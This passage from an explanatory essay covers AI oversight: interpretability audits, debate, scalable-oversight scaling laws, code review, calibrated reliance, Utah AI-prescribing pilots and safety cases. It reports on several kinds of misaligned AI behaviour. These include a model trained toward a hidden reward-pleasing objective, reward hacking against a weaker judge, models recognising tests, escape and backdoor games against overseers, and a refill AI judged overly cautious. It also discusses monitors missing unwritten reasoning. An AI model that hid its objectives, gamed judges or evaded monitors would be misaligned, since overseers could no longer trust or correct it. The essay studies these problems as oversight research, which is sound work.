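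Harm features interacted with a refusal feature and drew the model's attention away from the correct option. When the researchers suppressed that one refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. This case is unusually clear because the questions were simple and the researchers knew the right answers. They describe the work as preliminary.

The newest approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A closer reconstruction implies that the description captured more of what was in the activation.

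Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model apparently took itself to be in a test but didn't mention it. Testers need this information to estimate *r*. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions. A description could carry enough information to rebuild an activation and still include invented details, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

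### Blind audits

People who already know what a model is doing can easily find a convincing story in its internals. Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by not telling the people who examined the model what its objective was. A separate group had trained the model to do whatever it believed would score highly with the scoring programs used in training. The model had learned what these programs supposedly rewarded from invented documents, much like those in the o3 study. According to these documents, the programs gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it was unsuitable.

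Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and they found the objective using feature dictionaries, searches through that data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four teams and doesn't separate the value of internal evidence from that of training data, which companies seldom show to outsiders. The teams were also looking for a planted objective, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since partly separated the two sources of evidence. AI agents that used the group's written descriptions did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without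 its training data.

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. It did so partly because models' written reasoning was becoming less informative, and partly because investigations of incidents like the one in July often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

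Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Testers could use these monitors to set aside runs in which the model recognised that it was being tested. If a monitor flagged 900 of 1,000 runs, testers could discard those and base their estimate on the other 100. They would still need to know how many recognised tests the monitor had missed, and they have no correct labels to check it against when a model never wrote down its thoughts.

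## Checking work the checker could not have done

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, a student can confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that mathematicians had failed to find. But much of what people want from a human-level system takes nearly as much skill to check as to produce.

### Where checking is easier than finding

A reader can check a finished Sudoku by looking once at each row, column and box, but solving it may require trying many combinations. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with a reliable check could find an answer by testing candidates one at a time, so checking helps by avoiding that search. If a task involves little searching, checking saves little work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) puts factual recall in this group. To confirm the date of a treaty, a checker has to know the date or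 look it up. Checking can even be harder than producing the work. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of code that is fairly easy to write but needs a full audit to show that it has no security holes.

Long arguments are hard to check because a single bad step can invalidate them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that language models judged the steps of difficult mathematical solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. That is encouraging, but a small chance of misjudging each step adds up over a long argument, as an agent's errors do over a long task.

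Research judgement is even harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research tasks in which human approval doesn't indicate that the work is correct, such as deciding what a set of results implies about a model's safety. Strategic advice is also hard to judge by its results. If an AI system advises a firm to enter a new market, the results may take years to arrive, and the firm will never learn what would have happened if it had stayed out.

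### When the answer key is wrong

Testers usually avoid these difficulties by choosing questions with known answers, but even experts sometimes get the answers wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The researchers asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, and ran each agent once. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

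Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions and a model on 2%, and they are never wrong on the same question. They disagree on 7% of questions, and the key is wrong in five of every seven disagreements. A tester who always sides with the key would give the model an error rate of 7% instead of 2%. Looking into each disagreement fixes this, but it won't reveal mistakes that the model shares with the expert who wrote the key, perhaps because both relied on the same faulty formula.

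Other physics tests have had worse answer keys. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, on which a model had been marked wrong. It found the test at fault for 86, the grader for 4 and the model for 8. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%.

*OpenProblemBench* (2026) has no answer key because its 82 questions come from unsolved problems in mathematics and physics. It relies on several evaluators, but they may share errors, so their agreement doesn't measure how often they are all wrong.

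### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker without an answer key can still ask questions that a liar would struggle to answer consistently. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited abilities questions a more powerful prover and picks some of the questions at random. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) uses a textbook example in which the verifier can't tell red from green and the prover claims that two wallets have different colours.

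1. The verifier holds up one wallet in each hand, and the prover tells her which is red.
2. She puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them.
3. She holds them up again and asks which is red.

If the wallets look the same to the prover, he has a 50% chance of answering correctly in each round. The chance that he gets 20 rounds right by luck is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

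The verifier still can't see the colours. She has learned only that the prover can tell the wallets apart, perhaps by a scratch on the leather.

Carlson proposes using such proofs to check that an AI system and each later system are safe. Somebody would first have to express safety in a form that allows this kind of questioning, but Carlson acknowledges that the field lacks a precise definition of "safe". The method is more promising for mathematical claims than for contract summaries.

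### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting a second AI system find the right questions. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the most damaging point against the other. This method depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

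Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, a program that runs in polynomial time takes the place of the human judge. Polynomial time roughly means the program stays practical to run as questions get longer.

| What the judge sees | When the answer is "yes" | Problems this can solve |
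|---|---|---|
| Only the question | the judge works it out alone | P |
| Evidence *x* from Alice | some *x* convinces the judge | NP |
| Evidence *x*, then an objection *y* from Bob | some *x* convinces the judge whatever *y* Bob chooses | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating statements | Alice can win whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a practical amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. One example is counting the primes in a huge range. A small range shows how the debate works. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. Bob then picks the count he thinks is false.

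1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She claims one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
3. She claims one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
4. She claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. The judge divides 15 by 3.

The debate takes four rounds for 16 numbers and only about 40 for a trillion. The judge just adds pairs of numbers and checks whether one number is prime.

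Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Bob also has to know which half is false, so he must be able to count the primes himself.

### Experiments with debate

Early experiments often let debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) used this setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. The advantage shrinks when judges can also read the passage, so some of it probably comes from debaters quoting the relevant lines.

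Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer. However, the researchers chose at random which answer the consultant argued for, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. When judges could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat letting them answer alone.

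Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate improved the judge's score in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals had no measurable effect. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but developers could test with little effort whether a critic recognises wrong solutions better than the judge before relying on it.

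Studies with human judges are rarer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. The debate group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

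The rise was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The debate group also started lower, and with only about 100 people per group, the final nine-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

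Other experiments cast doubt on the claim that lying is harder. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people weren't confident of an answer, language models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. Those models had no opponent to expose them, but an opponent may not be enough. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 62% of judges chose the side whose case contained a cognitive bias. Only two of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that side, which is suggestive, but the sample is very small.

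Debate may be more useful in training, where a model has many chances to learn what its judge will wrongly accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising after the share of correct answers began to fall. When the model also had to argue against each solution as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

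Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with the answer key instead of a judge. The stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. In early runs, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They note that this limit can prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw.

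### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. They rated both sides on the Elo scale from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *g* and its opponent's is *h*, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((*h* − *g*)/400)).

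A player rated 400 points lower therefore wins one game in eleven. The researchers used four games:

- **Debate:** the overseer judges which debater is right.
- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- **Backdoor Code:** the overseer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- **Wargames:** the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

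People might oversee a much stronger system by using a trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trusting that one to oversee the next. All the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, but the game's rules favour the overseer by 400 points, a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With four steps of 100 points, each has an 85% chance, but the chance that all four succeed is only 52%, so adding steps eventually lowers the overall chance of success.

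For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight in steps would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates were lower for stronger systems. These figures come from simple games, and better-designed oversight might do better. The debate figure also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even if the 51.7% figure is accurate, it would be far too low for a system that could do serious harm.

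### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of Alice's claim was false. But Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the opponent to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that an enormous number is prime. Fast tests show both of them that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If only one range contains a factor and he picks at random, he will pick a true claim 99.9% of the time and lose.

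An earlier proposal avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining every piece of the code. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debate but changed Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones.
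2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob can now give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which fits with one of the 1,000 claims being false. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't show that any of his estimates is badly wrong, so he wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average without much more computation than the prover uses.

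The method rejects some correct arguments in order to keep out bad ones, as a sound but incomplete program checker does, and this limits the problems it can handle. If the number really were prime, Bob could give the same estimates, and each would be off by only 0.1%. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. A programmer could make a stable case with many overlapping tests, so that doubts about one test wouldn't matter much.

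The main theorem in an early version of the paper had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed it.

### More code than people can review

Even when people can check the work, they may not have time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged.

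| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

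The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse. If the less closely reviewed code had often broken the product straight away, developers would probably have reverted more of it.

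But developers can revert a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. A security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and badly organised code can work for years while making every later change harder. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. And although the share of changes reverted stayed constant, the number of reverts rose because developers were making many more changes.

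*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less clear pattern in 2,135 public repositories of AI-related code. Human review was typically about eight percentage points less common for changes with traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come mostly from a few people who submit a lot of code.

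A company in this position could have experienced developers closely examine a random sample of the changes that nobody commented on. If they found no serious faults in 300 changes, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of such faults at no more than about 1%, provided the developers could recognise a serious fault.

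## How people decide how far to rely on a system

Most people who use an AI system read an answer and decide whether to act on it, without ever auditing a random sample of the system's work. Their reliance is *calibrated* if they rely on the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

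Suppose two lawyers, Ana and Ben, each read the same 100 answers from a model about a batch of contracts, and 80 of the answers are right.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Agreement with the model | 88% | 88% |
| Correct final answers, if they fix every mistake they catch | 84 | 92 |

A study that measured only agreement with the system would show no difference between Ana and Ben. Accepting every answer would have given 80 correct answers. Ana's checking added four to that total, and Ben's added twelve.

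*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) gives the standard account of how such differences arise. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Reliance depends on trust, but also on workload and people's confidence in their own ability. For example, a tired lawyer may accept an answer she doesn't much trust.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also ask whether trust varies with the system's abilities, and whether people trust particular functions or the system as a whole. If a model gets 98% of standard leases right but only half of merger agreements, a lawyer who trusts it moderately on both will check too many leases and too few merger agreements.

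People can base their trust on a system's performance, on how it works, or on the purpose its designers had in mind. Lee and See thought that feelings and analogies also affect trust, often more than analysis does.

Seeing a system fail can lead people to rely on it too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. But when a model rarely makes mistakes, people have little reason to be wary. If 1% of its answers are wrong and a user carefully checks 20 of them, she has an 82% chance of finding no errors, and she may reasonably doubt that checking is worth the effort.

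### Showing the model's reasoning

Users who can see how a model reached its answer might notice when it has overlooked something. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people playing hiring managers.

Each participant judged 40 candidates with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20, the participant and the model both had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, the participant also had a rating of personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula for the right decision. The researchers told participants that the model lacked this rating.

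Participants made an initial decision, saw the model's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one. A third of the participants saw only the words "AI is thinking" while they waited. Another third saw one chain of reasoning, and the rest saw three chains that all reached the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
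|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when the participant had an extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained with the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly disagreed with the model more often when they had information it lacked, but those who saw its reasoning disagreed less often. Whether the reasoning was brief or extensive did not significantly affect agreement.

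This is good evidence that reasoning can make people agree with a model when they have grounds to doubt it. But "crowds out" is a strong description, because people who saw the extensive reasoning still got more than four-fifths of the benefit of the extra rating. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when it made sense to rely on the model, so some of the difference in gains may come from a better starting point.

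The participants never learned which of their decisions were right, whereas real managers sometimes do. Experts might resist the model more because they are confident in their own knowledge, or less because it uses their field's jargon. The displayed reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, in which case it can falsely reassure even a careful reader.

### Persuasive explanations and fluent mistakes

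*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give readers something to check that a consistent explanation without sources doesn't.

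*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Users were better at judging whether answers were correct when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

Simple expressions of doubt can help too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

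This works only if a model expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong, which most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested failed to do. If its doubt is misplaced, users will reject good answers along with bad ones.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole effort to win users' trust with explanations is misguided. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and if it did so perfectly, people could use the simpler model instead. The paper cites a review of 34 explanation systems, most of which gave shallow explanations. The most helpful kind let users interact with the system, but few did. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

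That is sound advice for a tool whose predictions people can later check against events. It helps less when a system produces strategic advice or a proof too long for an expert to follow. Explanations can still show where a system goes wrong, and Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations help developers debug.

### The comparison with human experts

Patients seldom check a surgeon's reasoning, and most couldn't. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to accept an expert's conclusion without knowing, or even being able to understand, the expert's reasons. If so, opacity alone doesn't make it irrational to rely on an AI system. People need other grounds, and with human experts they often use track records, credentials and liability.

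A track record can be informative even to someone who knows nothing about the subject. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson can't follow the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. AI systems can build such records quickly, since a model may handle more cases in a week than a doctor does in a career.

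A company can replace its model overnight and keep the name, though the new version may not have the same abilities, whereas a surgeon with twenty good years behind her will be much the same surgeon next month. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. A model's record on one task is also weaker evidence of its ability on similar tasks than a person's record would be. Most doctors who can treat a rare skin disease can treat ordinary acne, but testers can't assume the same of a model.

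Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. A medical exam tests only a small part of what a doctor needs to know. It works for people because candidates have also spent years in supervised training, and because examiners know roughly which human abilities go together. A model could pass the exam and then make a mistake that no examiner would think to test for in a person.

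The physician Eric Bressman described an earlier Utah prescribing pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Bressman and others don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. That seems right, but the tests would need to be different. For example, it would be useful to ask a model the same question in twenty wordings, which would be a strange way to test a doctor.

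Liability gives a doctor a reason to take care and gives injured patients a way to get compensation. A model has no savings or licence to lose, so liability has to work through the company that sells it. The company can respond with more testing and tighter limits. But if a fault affects thousands of patients in the same way, much of the harm may occur before the first case reaches court.

It also has to be clear who is liable. In the earlier Utah pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Mello found the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries, but Drug Topics (2026) quotes a statement that Doctronic has acknowledged its own and its physicians' liability. A company physician remains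 the named prescriber even once the AI decides independently. That gives patients someone to hold responsible, but the physician will not have seen most of the decisions.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI can issue first prescriptions for acne. A patient photographs her face and answers questions about her medical history. The app scores the severity of her acne and selects from a list of preapproved creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills or controlled substances, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

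The state extends its reliance on the app in stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

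The state's account is somewhat stricter at the start. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agree with its AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the "hard stops" that should block a prescription. Reviews are then weekly, and later monthly, covering at least 10% of prescriptions.

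Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Results from the Doctronic pilot show why such figures need careful interpretation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that company physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed that request, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved the renewal. The second physician apparently looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could only raise the AI's agreement rate. A second review of the cases the first physician approved might also have found mistakes.

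If reviewers find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients, they can use the 3/*n* rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is no more than about 3%. A clean record over 500 patients would lower the limit to about 0.6%, which could still mean up to 60 serious errors among 10,000 users. That may be acceptable for mild acne creams, because most mistakes would do little lasting harm, but it would be far too many for a heart drug.

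If the reviewing physicians catch only three-quarters of the serious errors, these limits rise to 4% and 0.8%. The physicians mostly see what the app has collected, so when a patient forgets to mention a medicine, both can make the same mistake. They may also lean towards a recommendation already on the screen. Chen and colleagues' participants moved towards the model's answer even though they had to decide for themselves first. The state could measure how many errors physicians catch by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue.

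Some errors will also be too rare or too slow to appear. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual condition that the app mistakes for acne, the chance of seeing at least one such patient is only 10% in the first 100 patients and 39% in the first 500. A skin reaction that takes weeks to develop won't show up in a review on the day of the prescription.

A single total can also hide big differences between treatments. Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 drugs, and the original rule let it move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed this to 250 for each group of medications. This is an improvement because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants.

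Doctors pressed for closer supervision. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, partly because the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The state let the pilot continue and set up a working group with the board. In an early update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

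Reviewing every prescription indefinitely would also have drawbacks. Physicians judged Doctronic's AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew a prescription, and a patient who can't get an appointment may go without treatment. This kind of under-reliance is easy to miss because nobody files an incident report when a prescription isn't written.

Once physicians review only a sample, they may take a while to notice a problem. Suppose Nolla's app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain serious errors. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The state therefore also depends on patients and pharmacists to report problems. The company must tell regulators about any severe reaction within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

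## Safety cases and outside evaluators

To decide whether Nolla's acne app could prescribe by itself, Utah's officials had to combine several kinds of evidence, such as how often physicians agreed with it and which patients it turned away. Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear safety systems write such reasoning down as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reader who rejects the conclusion can point to the step that fails.

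### Claims, evidence and arguments

As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, the claims in a safety case state properties of the system or its surroundings, and the evidence is the observations, measurements or experiments that support some of those claims. The argument combines smaller claims into larger ones until it reaches a single claim at the top.

Engineers begin by listing hazards and changing the design to deal with them. If fire is a hazard, they can remove whatever might ignite. If they can't, they add a system to put fires out, and the failure of that system becomes a new hazard. They then have to show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program does no harm. In ordinary software, this last task might involve checking the unused part of a code library. The task is much bigger for a language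 model, because a firm that wants lease summaries gets a system that can also write computer programs and threatening letters.

The law firm from earlier examples could write a short safety case for using its model on standard leases. Its top claim would be that at most 1% of the summaries will contain a serious error.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | On leases like those in the test, at most 1% of summaries contain a serious error | Lawyers found no serious errors in 400 summaries, and caught 36 of 40 errors that a colleague had planted |
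| B | The model in use is the one the firm tested | The vendor's contract fixes the version, and the firm's software records it |
| C | The model treats leases the same way in use as in the test | The test leases went through the normal work queue with no special label |
| D (weakest step) | The leases that staff submit will resemble those in the test | A written rule about what counts as a standard lease |

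For step A, the 3/*n* rule gives a limit of 0.75%, which rises to about 0.83% if the lawyers catch only nine errors in ten. Step D is the weakest because its only support is a rule that busy staff may ignore. Suppose the firm is 95% confident in each of A, B and C but only 70% confident in D. Its confidence that all four hold is then between 55% and 70%, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Testing thousands more leases would strengthen A but would not raise the firm's confidence in all four above 70%. The firm would do better to have a lawyer regularly check a sample of what staff submit.

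Classical safety cases rely on a nearly complete understanding of a system's critical parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. If simple guards surround the AI, a case can rest on the guards, with as few claims as possible about the model. For example, an automatic check of the dates and sums in a summary would support the claim that none were invented, however the model behaves, though it wouldn't catch a missing clause.

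In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it wouldn't cause one even though it could, or that a credible AI adviser judges it safe. The first kind gets harder to defend as models improve. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case of the second kind for an agent that might leak secrets from the AI company that uses it. Testers build versions of the model that deliberately try to leak data, and the developers see whether their controls stop them. The case depends on whether the testers drew out the model's full ability to leak data, whether the controls work as well in use as in the tests, and whether the developers are cautious when they estimate the risk in use from the test results.

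OpenAI has begun to write safety cases too, and it has asked Apollo Research to examine claims of this sort. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four:

1. Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests don't elicit subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

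The fourth claim looks weakest, since recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This also weakens the third claim, because if the monitors miss that reasoning, a clean internal record may only mean that nobody noticed an attempt.

### Confirmation bias

The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to safety cases in general because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the main dangers. Leveson would rather have analysts try to show that a system is unsafe.

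Bloomfield and Rushby want every safety case to go through "dialectical examination", in which people look for reasons to doubt it. A written argument makes this easier because critics can challenge a particular step. The examination is convincing only if the critics have no stake in the outcome and can see the evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, reviewed the report. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that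 AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

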